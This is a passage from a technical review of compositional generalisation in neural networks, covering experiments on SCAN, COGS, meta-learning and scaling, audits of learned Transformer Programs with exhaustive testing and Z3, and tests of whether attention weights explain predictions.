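Adjusting the relative size of the word embeddings and the position vectors added to them also improved generalisation, since a much larger vector can obscure a smaller one. Csordás and colleagues compared three ways of scaling them. On COGS, the three methods scored 62%, 78% and 80% on the unfamiliar sentences, but all scored 100% on ordinary held-out sentences. The ordinary score alone therefore gave no reason to prefer one method over another.

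This affects the new results too. Most of these benchmarks have no separate validation set of unfamiliar examples, and Csordás and colleagues studied the effect of their settings on the test data itself. Some of the improvement may therefore come from choosing settings that suit these particular tests. That is unlikely to explain a rise from 35% to 81%, especially since nearly two thirds of it came from just not stopping training early.

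### The end-of-sequence decision

A transformer writes its output one token at a time and stops when it produces an end marker. In SCAN's length split, every training output ends by the 22nd action, so a network can learn to stop at the positions where the training outputs stopped. *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* reports that a transformer scored 0% on the length split when its own end marker determined where the output stopped, and 53% when the experimenters ignored the marker and cut off the output at the correct length.

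Csordás and colleagues attribute the problem mainly to absolute position vectors. If every position has its own vector, the network gets no training in writing the 30th action. They replaced these vectors with relative position encodings, which make attention depend on the distance between two tokens. The previous token is then one step away at position 30, just as at position 10. They also tried the Universal Transformer, which shares weights between all layers so that an operation learned in one layer is available in every other.

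The researchers raised the length limit on training outputs in small steps to separate the effect of length from that of unfamiliar combinations. The original split withholds every phrase like "jump around left thrice", which takes 24 actions, from training. The middle two columns of the table below are independent counts from SCAN's grammar and do not appear in the paper. The accuracies are medians of five runs.

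| Longest training output | Training commands with such a phrase | Score if a network fails on exactly the test commands with such a phrase | Relative positions | Relative positions and shared layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 actions | 0 | 19.8% | 20% | 20% |
| 24 actions | 8 | 12.5% | 12% | 12% |
| 25 actions | 200 | 6.1% | 31% | 71% |
| 26 actions | 712 | 7.3% | 61% | 100% |
| 27 actions | 1,160 | 8.8% | 100% | 100% |

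At the two lowest limits, the scores are almost exactly what a network would get if it had no trouble with length but failed on every command containing the missing phrase. The match doesn't prove that the network failed on those particular commands, but Csordás and colleagues also conclude that the remaining difficulty is with unseen combinations. A few hundred examples among more than 17,000 training commands removed most of that difficulty.

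Built-in structure keeps an advantage on the original split, where Chen and colleagues' stack machine scored 100%, but without its word categories, three of its five runs also ended at about 20%. A network that can repeat "turn around left" three times can do the same with "jump around left" only if it treats "jump" as the same kind of word as "turn", and neither relative positions nor a stack provides that shared category.

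Tuning also barely improved accuracy on new combinations in CFQ. That benchmark's training and test sets are chosen to differ as much as possible in how their questions combine parts, and the best transformer scored only about 10% on two of the three splits. Better settings can therefore remove failures unrelated to rules, such as stopping too soon, but they don't give a network information about which combinations are equivalent.

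### Training on more rules

Training data can supply some of that information. In *Can Neural Networks Learn Symbolic Rewriting?*, Piotrowski, Urban and colleagues (2019) trained a separate LSTM with attention for each of 20 rewrite rules taken from computer-generated mathematical proofs. For the rules with more than 1,000 training examples, accuracy on new expressions was between 79% and 90%. Each model was tested on the same rule it was trained on, so the results show that a network can learn a rule but not that it can apply an unfamiliar one. Piotrowski and colleagues also warned about near-duplicates in such data. In one collection of integration problems by other researchers, 76% of the test problems they checked matched a training problem once they ignored constants and signs.

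Zhang and colleagues' experiment on rule diversity tested unfamiliar rules by giving the model each rule as part of its input. A second version of the study, reported in *From Symbolic Tasks to Code Generation* (Zhang, Wang and Charton, 2024), also varied how often the pattern occurred in each string. The model had to replace only the leftmost occurrence, and the test strings contained between 1 and 20 occurrences.

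| Occurrences in each training string | 2,000 rules | 1,000 rules | 500 rules | 200 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 41% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 88% | 71% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 73% | 28% | 7% | 0% |
| 1, 5, 10, 15 or 20 | 94% | 94% | 62% | 0% |

With 1,000 rules, mixing the numbers of occurrences raised accuracy to 94%, from at most 71% without mixing. But varying the strings could not make up for too few rules, since accuracy was 0% in every row with 200 rules.

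The kind of rule mattered as well as the number. Zhang and colleagues trained some models only on rules with repeated letters, such as aaabbb → bbbccc. These models handled new rules of the same form but failed completely on less restricted ones. Adding rules built from repeated groups of letters (abcabc) did not help. When the researchers also added rules built from mirrored groups (abccba), models trained on enough rules could apply ordinary rules outside all three families. This is likely because a shortcut that works for one or two families does not fit all three, while the general operation does. Zhou and colleagues' diversity condition rests on the same idea.

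The experimenters also included strings that did not contain the pattern, for which the correct output was the unchanged input. Models trained on few rules copied the input every time. Models trained on more than roughly 400 rules learned both to recognise when a rule applies and to apply it. An interpreter for Markov algorithms needs this ability because it has to skip rules that don't match.

Rules with variables are harder, because the model must first work out what the variables stand for. Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024) tested such rules with algebra in *Only-IF*. Given the rule *a*² − *b*² = (*a* + *b*)(*a* − *b*) and a long expression containing (2*x* + 5)² − (3*y* − 6)², the model must recognise that *a* is 2*x* + 5 and *b* is 3*y* − 6, rewrite that part, and leave the rest alone. They trained Mistral-7B, a language model with about seven billion parameters, on 50,000 examples. With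 the number of examples fixed, training on more rules made the model more accurate on rules it had not seen.

In all these experiments, the model receives the rule and makes one replacement. It doesn't have to discover the rule, choose between rules that both match, or keep applying rules until none matches. Repeated replacement is harder because errors accumulate. If each step is correct 94% of the time and errors are independent, ten steps in a row are all correct only 54% of the time. Zhang and colleagues identify reliability over many rewrites as a practical difficulty. The experiments do show that a standard transformer can learn from data the general replacement operation that RewriteNets and similar designs build into the architecture.

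### Practice at learning new words

A model can also learn to infer rules from examples. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) trained a standard transformer with about 1.4 million parameters on 100,000 small language-learning tasks, called episodes. Each episode has a randomly generated grammar, with four rules that translate single words and three that define functions. The transformer receives 14 study examples and a new instruction, but not the grammar, and must produce the right output. A word may stand for a colour in one episode and a function in the next, so storing its meaning in the weights doesn't help. The transformer has to learn how to infer meanings from the study examples, which is why the method is called meta-learning.

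The researchers then fixed the weights and tested the transformer on a grammar kept out of training. "Dax" means RED, "wif" means GREEN and "lug" means BLUE. "Fep" repeats the preceding colour three times, so "dax fep" means RED RED RED. "Kiki" swaps what comes before and after it, so "dax kiki lug" means BLUE RED. A third function word, "blicket", makes "wif blicket dax" mean GREEN RED GREEN. One of the harder instructions was "wif blicket dax kiki lug", which means BLUE GREEN RED GREEN.

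Twenty-five people took the same test, studying 14 instructions and answering 10 new ones, and 80.7% of their answers were exactly right. When Lake and Baroni sampled answers from the transformer, 82.4% were right. On outputs longer than any in the study examples, people scored 72.5% and the transformer 77.8%. The transformer's figures come from the most systematic of ten training runs, and that run scored 100% when the model gave its most probable answers. The same architecture, trained in the usual way on only the 14 study instructions, scored 0% in all ten runs.

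The transformer also made some of the same mistakes as people, such as translating each word into exactly one colour. This similarity is weaker evidence than the accuracy because the researchers trained the model to make such mistakes. They replaced the correct answer with one containing a typical human error in about 20% of the training queries, a proportion they chose to match human accuracy.

For SCAN and COGS, Lake and Baroni created episodes by shuffling word meanings in the existing training data. "Jump" might mean WALK in one SCAN episode and LOOK in another. The table gives accuracy averaged over five runs.

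| Test | Transformer, ordinary training | Transformer, meta-learning |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, "jump" | 0.7% | 99.8% |
| SCAN, "around right" | 48.9% | 99.96% |
| SCAN, "opposite right" | 0% | 99.9% |
| COGS, familiar structures with words in new places | 93.9% | 99.1% |
| SCAN, length split | – | 0% |
| COGS, three kinds of new sentence structure | – | 0% |

The network fails completely in the last two rows. Shuffling the verbs gives it practice in using one verb wherever it has seen another, but no practice with longer outputs or deeper sentences. In the colour task, the episodes did include instructions longer than the study examples, and the transformer handled them. Lake and Baroni conclude that the method works when a new episode resembles the training episodes, even if its test items don't resemble its study examples.

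COGS has 18 types of lexical test and three types of structural test. If all 21 count equally, a model that gets 93.9% on the lexical tests and 0% on the structural ones scores 80.5% overall, close to the tuned transformer's 81%. The large improvement that Csordás and colleagues achieved is therefore compatible with no progress on new sentence structures. *ReCOGS* complicates this conclusion, since some of the structural failures may come from the benchmark's notation.

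Meta-learning adds no rules to the architecture, but the designers still had to decide what to vary. For SCAN, they shuffled six basic words and kept the meanings of words such as "twice" and "around" fixed. For COGS, they shuffled words within grammatical classes such as common nouns and infinitives. These choices give the network information about which words are interchangeable, much as the categories did in Chen and colleagues' system. This information is easier to add to training data than to an architecture, and the trained network can deviate from it. It does not help an auditor, though, because the inferred grammar exists only in the transformer's internal vectors.

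### Does scale remove the need for structure?

*A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023) describes a 2022 study in which Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned language models of different sizes to translate sentences into formal representations. Larger models generally did no better on new combinations than smaller ones, and sometimes did worse. When the models learned from examples in the prompt instead, accuracy rose with size, but smaller fine-tuned models were still more accurate.

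Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, reached a more favourable conclusion with artificial tasks whose parts they could control exactly. They start with *M* modules, each a matrix of numbers, and build a task by combining up to *K* of them. The task is then to compute

*f*(*x*) = Ω ReLU(Σ *z*ₖ Θₖ *x*),

where *x* is a list of input numbers, Θₖ is the matrix of module *k*, and *z*ₖ is the strength with which the task uses it. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and Ω is a matrix that all tasks share. Three modules out of 16 can be chosen in 560 ways, even before the strengths are varied, and the number of tasks grows exponentially with *K*. The network receives *x* and a description of the task, trains on some of the combinations, and must then compute the function for others.

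Most of the experiments used plain feed-forward networks, with no attention and no built-in modules. As Redhardt and colleagues increased the number of training tasks and the size of the network, the share of variance explained on the withheld combinations approached 100%. The number of training tasks needed for this grew more slowly than the total number of tasks. Networks succeeded whether the description was a list of the modules, a sentence naming them, or a set of worked examples, though some forms required a larger network. Transformers needed less data than feed-forward networks.

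This result is not obvious, because a larger network also has more room to memorise. Redhardt and colleagues suggest that networks learn the general solution because it is simpler. They prove that a feed-forward network can approximate the whole family of tasks with a number of neurons that grows linearly with *M*, whereas memorising every task takes exponentially many. They acknowledge that it remains open whether training is guaranteed to find this compact solution.

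Scaling worked only when the training tasks adequately covered the space of combinations. Every module had to appear somewhere in training, and modules that appeared very rarely lowered accuracy. The modules also had to be connected. If modules 1 and 2 are only ever combined with each other, and the same holds for modules 3 and 4, the data fit several systems that give different results when module 1 is combined with module 3. More data of the same kind cannot resolve this ambiguity. SCAN's "jump" split has a similar gap, because "jump" never occurs in training with any other word. A learner can only solve it by assuming that "jump" behaves like the other verbs, and that assumption has to come from the architecture, from other data or from how the experimenters arrange the training.

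Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) found similar results on images. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, they varied the amount of data and the range of combinations separately, and found that the range of combinations drove generalisation. For natural language, nobody knows the full set of parts and rules that produced the data, so nobody can directly check whether a training set covers it, a limitation that Redhardt and colleagues acknowledge. Their tests also used a fixed maximum number of components, so they don't cover longer or more deeply nested inputs.

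Redhardt and colleagues also trained a linear decoder, which multiplies a network's internal activations by a matrix, to recover the modules in use. It succeeded on the networks that generalised and did much worse on those that didn't. When worked examples served as the task description, the decoder could not recover the modules from the description itself (it did worse than always guessing the average), but it recovered them from the third layer with 90% of the variance explained. The network had apparently inferred the modules from the examples. An ordinary network that generalises may therefore contain a representation that people can find and label. However, a decoder only shows that the information is present, and testing whether the network uses it would require intervening on it.

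### Rules in the prompt and labels in the input

A person can also supply structure to a language model by writing the procedure into the prompt. A 2022 language model solved at least 99% of SCAN's length split when given the worked examples in *Least-to-Most Prompting*, which show how to break long commands into shorter ones. The same model solved only 16% when it was prompted to reason step by step but not shown how to break up the commands.

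The prompt changed neither the model's architecture nor its weights, so it is not explicit structure under the definition used here. But people still supplied the decomposition, as Petruzzellis and colleagues did when they built the Neural Rewriting System's loop of selecting, solving and replacing. A fixed program ensures that the system follows this loop every time, while a prompted model may skip a step or write one that had no effect on its answer. The written steps are easy to read, but they may not faithfully explain how the model reached its answer.

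Position encodings raise a similar issue. Relative positions reflect the general assumption that distance matters more than absolute position, and a designer could adopt them without knowing anything about the task. Some labels are much more specific. In an addition problem, a designer could give the units digits of both numbers one label, the tens digits another, and so on. The network would then not have to discover which digits belong together, which is a large part of the method for addition. Zhou and colleagues' success with PARITY depended on this kind of help, since they added position labels to the input and had the model write down the running parity.

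A useful test is therefore whether an experimenter could have made the same change without knowing the rules behind the data. Longer training, relative positions and larger networks pass this test, but the PARITY format and the SCAN prompts fail it. Shuffling word meanings partly passes, because it requires knowing which words are interchangeable but not what they mean. By this standard, the clearest evidence that ordinary networks can do without built-in rules comes from tuned transformers on PCFG and on SCAN with slightly longer training outputs. The near-perfect scores on SCAN's original length split came from systems that were given more of the answer in advance.

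### ARC-AGI-2 and deployed systems

Lake and Baroni wrote in 2023 that systematic generalisation still seemed to be a challenge, or at least an open question, for large language models such as GPT-4. Deployed systems have improved greatly since then. In each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, the solver must work out a rule, designed to be unfamiliar, from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% in May 2025, and the company's GPT-5.6 Sol reached a verified 92.5% in July 2026.

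This is strong evidence that systems of this kind can infer new rules from a few examples. Anyone who argues for built-in rules on the grounds that these systems cannot do so, or that small networks trained on SCAN failed, now has to account for this evidence.

The result is much weaker evidence about dense attention, because OpenAI has not published the full design of either system and nobody outside the company can tell which components produced the improvement. The training data are also undisclosed and may include many puzzles in a similar style. In Lake and Baroni's experiments, such practice took the same small transformer from 0% to 100% on an unfamiliar grammar.

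Both systems also write long chains of reasoning before they answer, so they can propose a rule in words, try it on the example grids, and discard it if it fails. The text stores intermediate results and lets the model repeat a step as often as necessary, which a transformer can't do in a single pass. A benchmark score for one finished product can't show whether a rule-based network would do better or worse with the same training data and the same freedom to write out its reasoning.

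## Audits of transformers trained to become readable programs

Friedman and colleagues designed Transformer Programs so that training produces ordinary Python code. Anyone can therefore trace their answers, unlike those of the deployed systems that solve ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The networks are small and their tasks are simple, but they can show how much an auditor gains from readable code and how much still depends on testing.

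### Named variables and matching rules

In an ordinary transformer's residual stream, different pieces of information can overlap. In a Transformer Program, each piece is a named variable with its own part of the stream. The stream starts with two variables, the token and its position. A variable with *k* possible values takes up *k* entries, one of which is 1 while the rest are 0. Each attention head and feed-forward block adds one new variable and leaves the existing ones unchanged.

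The design restricts what each component can do:

- A categorical attention head reads one variable as its query, one as its key and one as its value. It has a table with a row for each query value, and each row names exactly one matching key value. The head copies the value from a single matching position. If several positions match, it takes the nearest, and if none does, it takes the first token of the sequence.
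- A numerical attention head uses the same kind of table but adds up a number over all matching positions. If that number is 1 everywhere, the head counts the matches.
- A feed-forward block reads two variables and returns a new one, so a person can write it out as a lookup table. For two variables with *k* values each, the table has *k*² entries.

A final classifier scores each possible answer by adding contributions from all the variables, then outputs the answer with the highest total. Its weights remain ordinary decimal numbers.

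Friedman and colleagues illustrated the design with a task in which letters and numbers alternate. Given "a1b2b2a", the network must output 1, because 1 followed the earlier "a". The trained program has two attention heads. The first copies the previous token to each position, so the position that holds "1" also stores "a". The second attends to a position whose stored token matches the current letter and copies that position's original token, which for the last "a" is "1". The program made no errors on the held-out test set.

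Allowing each query value to match only one key value keeps the code short but makes some simple conditions hard to express. For example, a sorting program would naturally use "smaller than", which needs one query value to match several key values. Friedman and colleagues tried a version that permits this. It performed about as well, but they found its programs harder to understand.

### Training discrete choices

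Training selects which variables a head reads and which key value belongs in each row. It starts with mixtures of the options, weighted by a softmax over noisy scores with a temperature, much as in RewriteNets. Friedman and colleagues lowered the temperature from 3.0 to 0.01 over 250 passes through the data. Without noise, two options with scores of 2 and 1 get shares of 0.58 and 0.42 at a temperature of 3. At 0.01, the lower-scoring option's share is below 10⁻⁴³.

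After training, the procedure keeps only the most likely option for every choice. It then turns each head into a Python function made of "if" statements and each feed-forward block into a lookup table. The Python code exactly copies this discrete network but may not agree with the soft network from earlier in training, so an auditor has to say which network a score is for.

### Accuracy and the gap to ordinary transformers

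Friedman and colleagues trained programs on seven algorithmic tasks from the work on RASP, with sequences of at most 8 or 16 tokens. Their best programs got more than 99% of output tokens right on five tasks, 98.4% on double histogram (counting how many distinct items share each item's frequency) and 75.7% on frequency ranking (listing the distinct items from most to least common).

Ordinary transformers did better on all of these tasks except the two histogram tasks, probably because the numerical heads in Transformer Programs are built to count. When Friedman and colleagues raised the maximum length and the number of symbols from 8 to 16, both kinds of network got worse, Transformer Programs much more so. In the hardest setting, the gap between them exceeded 50 percentage points.

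The results on English text were closer. A Transformer Program trained to find the names of people, organisations and places in news articles had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 76.1, compared with 70.5 for an ordinary transformer trained on the same data. Transformer Programs were also competitive on three of four text classification datasets. But a simple model based on word counts came within 1.2 points of them on those three, so these datasets are a weak test of what the attention rules add.

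An experiment on reversing strings shows that the gap on algorithmic tasks is so large because training fails to find solutions that the architecture can represent. A correct program exists for every length. It finds the position of the end marker, subtracts the current position and copies the token at the resulting position. Starting from random settings, three training runs produced programs that got only 23% to 24% of tokens right. When Friedman and colleagues set the attention choices and the feed-forward block's inputs by hand and trained the rest, the runs reached 99.9%, 99.9% and 80.8%. Leaving only the second attention layer's choice of variables to training reduced accuracy to between 14% and 20%.

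Readable rules did not guarantee success on longer inputs either. Oosterlaar, Beekman and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Transformer Programs even better*, trained programs on sequences up to a certain length and tested them on sequences up to ten tokens longer. Training on a wider range of lengths usually helped, but on most tasks accuracy on the longer sequences stayed well below accuracy on the training lengths. The form of the code suggests why. A head that copies the previous token contains a list of entries, such as "from position 3, look at position 2" and "from position 4, look at position 3", rather than the general rule "look one position back". Training never sets the entries for positions that its examples don't reach.

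### Scoring whole answers

Lee, Oozeer and Quirke audited Transformer Programs in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, published in October 2026. They used Friedman and colleagues' seven tasks and two addition tasks that Oosterlaar and colleagues had introduced. For each task they trained 48 configurations with five random seeds each, for a total of 2,160 baseline models. They also corrected two faults in the program that generated the addition problems, so their addition scores aren't comparable with earlier ones.

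Earlier evaluations counted correct tokens. Lee and colleagues also counted complete answers, in which every scored token must be right. The table shows the model they selected for each task.

| Task | Complete answers correct | Tokens correct |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Histogram | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Reversal | 99.79% | 99.96% |
| Bracket matching, one type | 98.60% | 99.89% |
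| Double histogram | 97.45% | 98.41% |
| Bracket matching, two types | 95.75% | 99.35% |
| Addition with a letter marking each digit | 39.66% | 91.52% |
| Frequency ranking | 16.45% | 82.89% |
| Addition | 2.73% | 75.12% |

Small error rates per token compound over an answer. If each of seven tokens had an independent 82.89% chance of being right, all seven would be right 27% of the time, and the frequency ranking model did worse. Selecting the best models also hides much variation between seeds. With other seeds, the double histogram score fell as low as 32.0%, and three of the five addition seeds never produced a complete correct answer.

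More training data did not always improve accuracy. When Lee and colleagues requested 50,000 examples for frequency ranking instead of 20,000, average token accuracy fell from 81.8% to 69.2%.

### A histogram program that could not answer seven

The histogram program must count how often each value occurs in sequences of one to seven values drawn from six symbols. It had a perfect score on its sampled test set, but Lee and colleagues searched for an input it miscounts and found a sequence of seven copies of the symbol 4. The correct output is seven at every position, but the program returned six.

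The relevant part of the counting rule is easy to read:

```
elif q_token in {"4"}:
    return k_token == "4"
```

Each 4 matches every 4, so the numerical head adds seven ones and correctly gets seven. The classifier then scores its labels, one to six, and outputs six. It has no label for seven because the labels come from the training answers, and no training example contained seven equal values.

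A random test set is unlikely to reveal this. Only six of the 335,922 possible inputs consist of seven equal values. If all inputs are equally likely, a sample of 2,000 different ones (the size of Friedman and colleagues' test sets) has about a 3.5% chance of including any of the six.

Lee and colleagues next ran a model with the same configuration but a different seed on every possible input. It failed on all six inputs with seven equal values and on 36 of the 216 in which some value occurred six times, for a total of 42 failures. By the same calculation, a model with 42 failures would still get a perfect score on 2,000 random inputs about 78% of the time. The missing label explains at most the six failures with seven equal values, since this model did have a label for six.

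### Retraining and checking every input

Lee and colleagues then changed the training data. They constructed 45% of the examples to contain large counts, and in 60% of those all the values were identical. This gave the classifier a label for seven and many more examples of six. They retrained the whole network with five seeds and ran each discrete model on all 335,922 inputs, and none made an error.

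This is a complete check of the models on that range of inputs, but it doesn't cover an eighth value or a seventh symbol. Lee and colleagues ran it on the discrete neural networks, not the Python programs, so its results apply to the programs only because the conversion is exact.

The repaired program doesn't work quite as its readable parts suggest. One would expect it to count seven and then output the label seven. Lee and colleagues traced the scores for the input with seven 4s in one of the retrained models:

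| Contribution to the score | Answer six | Answer seven |
|---|---|---|
| The count, which is 7 | 8.769 | −7.019 |
| The sum of the counts at all seven positions, which is 49 | 102.845 | 192.605 |
| Everything else | −57.205 | −117.785 |
| Total | 54.409 | 67.800 |

The count itself favours the wrong answer. The program answers correctly because it also sums the counts, and this larger number outweighs the rest. A reader who found the counting rule and stopped there would describe the behaviour correctly but misunderstand how the program produces it.

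The same approach largely failed on sorting, where the baseline models made between 4 and 20 errors on 19,530 possible inputs. In one case, the program changed 3 3 3 3 3 3 into 1 3 3 3 3 3. Adding examples with many equal values corrected the inputs made of six equal values but caused new errors elsewhere, raising the average number of errors from 11 to 48. About 30 exploratory retraining runs with different mixtures produced one model without errors, but the other four models trained on the same mixture made between 1 and 68 errors.

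### Correct counts and a wrong ranking

Frequency ranking is a harder test of readability because the programs are much larger. For the input 1 3 4 3 4 4 4, the answer should be 4 3 1. The baseline program returned 4 4 1. Lee and colleagues followed the second output and found a head that had correctly counted four 4s. Its contribution changed the result:

| Contribution to the score | Answer 3 (correct) | Answer 4 |
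|---|---|---|
| Count of 4s | −8.584 | −1.445 |
| Everything else | 15.894 | 15.797 |
| Total | 7.310 | 14.353 |

Without the count, the correct answer would have been slightly ahead. With it, the program repeats the 4.

Lee and colleagues then trained a new program with more data and more ties between frequencies. Complete-answer accuracy rose from 16.45% to 57.60%, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the new test set also contained more ties and the network had larger variables. For the same input, the new program returned 4 1 1. It had correctly counted two 3s, but that count lowered the score for 3 by 8.129 and raised the score for 1 by 2.142, which was enough to give 1 the highest score.

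The arithmetic in these traces is exact, but the traces don't show how the ranking algorithm works. The count of 4s can also influence later components, so subtracting its direct contribution doesn't show what would happen if the head were removed. Each program has 96 learned components (16 attention heads and eight feed-forward blocks in each of four layers). Excluding the classifier weights, the baseline program is 2,145 lines long and the new one is 2,022. Lee and colleagues explained particular errors but did not recover the full algorithm of either program.

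Others had the same difficulty with smaller programs. Friedman and colleagues found that a sorting program of about 300 lines relied on heuristics, such as looking for a 1 when filling the early positions and a 4 when filling the later ones. Oosterlaar and colleagues could not follow the large-scale flow of information in the learned programs, though they thought this might be partly because of their inexperience with RASP.

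Better training would not necessarily make the programs simple. Lee and colleagues wrote a correct frequency ranking program by hand, using the same components. It has only two layers, but it needs a lookup table whose size grows roughly as *N*^*V*, where *N* is the sequence length and *V* is the number of symbols. With seven positions and six symbols, the table has about 118,000 entries. They don't claim that this is the smallest solution.

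### What is lost on the way to discrete code

A soft network can be much more accurate than the program extracted from it. Partway through training, after 71 passes through the data, a soft addition model answered 90.50% of problems completely correctly. The program Lee and colleagues extracted from that same saved model answered 14.16% correctly. Stricter scoring can't explain the difference, because the program's score ignored filler tokens that the soft model also had to get right.

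The likely cause is that later components adapt to mixtures. If a head reads 60% of its input from the token and 40% from the position, the rest of the network learns to use that combination. Keeping only the token then gives the later components an input they never received in training.

Longer training narrows this gap as the temperature falls, but it can also lower accuracy. The same addition run ended at 56.12% after 500 passes. On double histogram, all five retrained models exceeded 99.89% while still soft, but finished at 32.01%, 77.28%, 92.10%, 96.90% and 100%. An auditor can therefore learn little about the code from the best soft score.

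*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder version of the problem in a related design, the Discrete Transformer. The soft network's error fell first, and the difference between the soft and discrete networks disappeared somewhat later. The extracted programs were perfect on 20 of 24 tasks with whole-number answers, and accuracy on the other four ranged from 2% to 99%.

These programs can be very short. The code extracted for telling whether two successive bits *a* and *b* differ simplifies to *a* + *b* − 2*ab*, which is 1 when they differ and 0 otherwise. Zhang, Bi and colleagues obtain such formulas by fitting them to the inputs and outputs of each feed-forward block, so the resulting program approximates the network, whereas Friedman and colleagues' conversion reproduces it exactly. Zhang, Bi and colleagues also left out tasks whose rules their formulas couldn't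 express. A shorter program is easier to read, but an auditor would have to check that it matches the network.

### The cost of a solver

Lee and colleagues found many of their counterexamples with Z3, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions. The conditions describe the network's operations, the permitted inputs and a wrong answer. If Z3 finds a solution, the auditor runs the Python program on that input to confirm the error. If Z3 proves that no solution exists, the network has no such error on inputs of the length checked, provided the conditions describe the network and the task accurately. The conditions for frequency ranking left out the rule for ties, so passing the check would not have proved a program correct.

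The method found errors even in models with high scores. The reversal program answered 99.79% of its test problems correctly but turned 3 1 3 into 3 3 3. After the best changes to training, the selected models for six of the nine tasks still had known failures. For example, the best addition model scored 76.30% and gave 31 as the answer to 19 + 22.

Proving that no error exists takes a lot of computation. For one double histogram program, Z3 took 5,923 seconds (about 100 minutes) to check inputs of length seven (a start marker and six values). At length eight, it did not finish within eight hours. Lee and colleagues then ran the Python program on all 279,936 inputs of that length and found no errors. Running every input was feasible because there were so few. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ inputs of ten tokens.

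Solvers can do more with smaller programs. In *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs*, Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026) check programs in C-RASP, the counting language from the theory of length generalisation. They translate each program into a language for systems that process endless streams of data, which has fast checking tools, so a successful check covers strings of every length. In one application, they searched for a smaller program and accepted it only if the checker proved it equivalent to the original. This worked for 15 of 18 languages within a limit of 300 seconds, and the checks took between 10 and 91 seconds in total.

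Jiang and colleagues find these programs by making random changes to short C-RASP programs and keeping the changes that improve the fit to the examples, rather than by extracting them from a trained network. Their results show that solver checks are practical for a few readable rules, but don't establish whether they are practical for a learned program with 96 components.

### What an ordinary network would also allow

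Several steps of the histogram audit did not depend on readable code. The table compares these steps to what an auditor could do with an ordinary transformer of the same size, trained on the same task.

| Step | What it requires | Possible with an ordinary transformer? |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring complete answers | The outputs | Yes |
| Running all 335,922 inputs | The outputs | Yes |
| Noticing that there is no label for seven | The list of possible answers | Yes |
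| Seeing that the count was already correct | A named intermediate result | Not directly; the auditor must find the count among unlabelled numbers and confirm it by intervention |
| Dividing the final score by source | Contributions that add up | Partly; each block's contribution can be calculated, but it has no label |
| Searching with Z3 | An exact logical description | Harder; softmax doesn't translate as directly as lookup tables do |

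Exhaustive testing found all 42 failures and confirmed the repair, and it would have done both for an opaque network. All the failing inputs contained six or seven equal values, which suggested the remedy. Lee and colleagues present the missing label as a reason for the new training examples, but they also write that they analysed the code later. The histogram result is therefore stronger evidence for counterexamples and exhaustive testing than for reading code.

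Reading the code located the fault. The network had counted correctly and failed only when it chose a label, so changing the counting rule would not fix it. In frequency ranking, the code also made it possible to tell a wrong count from a correct count used wrongly, which test results alone can't do. But this has not yet led to a correct frequency ranking program. The audit also includes no ordinary transformers, so it can't show how many of the failures come from the constraints that made the code readable.

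Some ordinary transformers can also be turned into readable programs. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) extracts simple programs from transformers trained on single synthetic tasks. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) proposes converting parts of such networks into claims a solver can check. But the research group Neuroexplicit Models reports that the extraction often succeeds for networks that generalise to longer inputs and fails for those that don't. An auditor would have no program for the networks most likely to be wrong, whereas a Transformer Program produces code even when it has learned the wrong rule.

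## Reading explanations and rules out of trained attention

Most existing transformers weren't trained to become programs, so explaining one means working with what ordinary training produced. Attention weights are the easiest part to display, but researchers have disputed whether a heatmap that colours each word by its weight shows what the model based its answer on. Later work has tried to extract rules instead, first from single attention heads in a language model and then from whole small networks.

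### Changing the attention weights by hand

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) mainly tested recurrent networks that read a text in both directions and produce one vector per word. An attention layer averages these vectors, and a final layer turns the average into a prediction. The tasks included judging film reviews, classifying hospital notes and answering questions about news articles.

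If attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance. Jain and Wallace ranked the words of each text by attention weight and compared that ranking with two others. One was based on gradients, which measure how strongly the prediction responds to a small change in a word. The other was based on how much the prediction changed when they left the word out. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

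| Task | Attention and gradients, recurrent network | Attention and leaving words out, recurrent network | Attention and gradients, network without mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Type of anaemia | 0.42–0.43 | 0.42–0.44 | 0.81 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

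Ranges show the averages for the two classes. A τ of 0.37 means the rankings agree on 68.5% of word pairs, compared with 50% for unrelated rankings. The rankings agree much more closely in the last column, which is for a simpler network that processes each word separately before the attention layer.

Jain and Wallace then kept the word vectors fixed, shuffled the attention weights among the words 100 times, and recorded the median change in the prediction. In many texts the change was small even when one word had originally received a large share of the attention. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones but changed the prediction by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering), and often found them. For one negative film review, the original attention emphasised "waste" and the alternative emphasised "was", yet the network's output was 0.01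 both times (0 is negative and 1 is positive).

There were exceptions, such as when the network predicted that a patient had diabetes. Changing the attention then usually changed the prediction. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words in the hospital notes are very reliable signs of diabetes, so the prediction changes when the network no longer attends to them.

### What a weight leaves out

The structure of these networks explains how "waste" and "was" can be interchangeable. For a yes-or-no task, the prediction is

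σ(Σ *α*(*t*) *s*(*t*)), summed over the words *t*,

where *α*(*t*) is the attention weight on word *t*, *s*(*t*) is the score that the final layer would give to that word's vector alone, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1.

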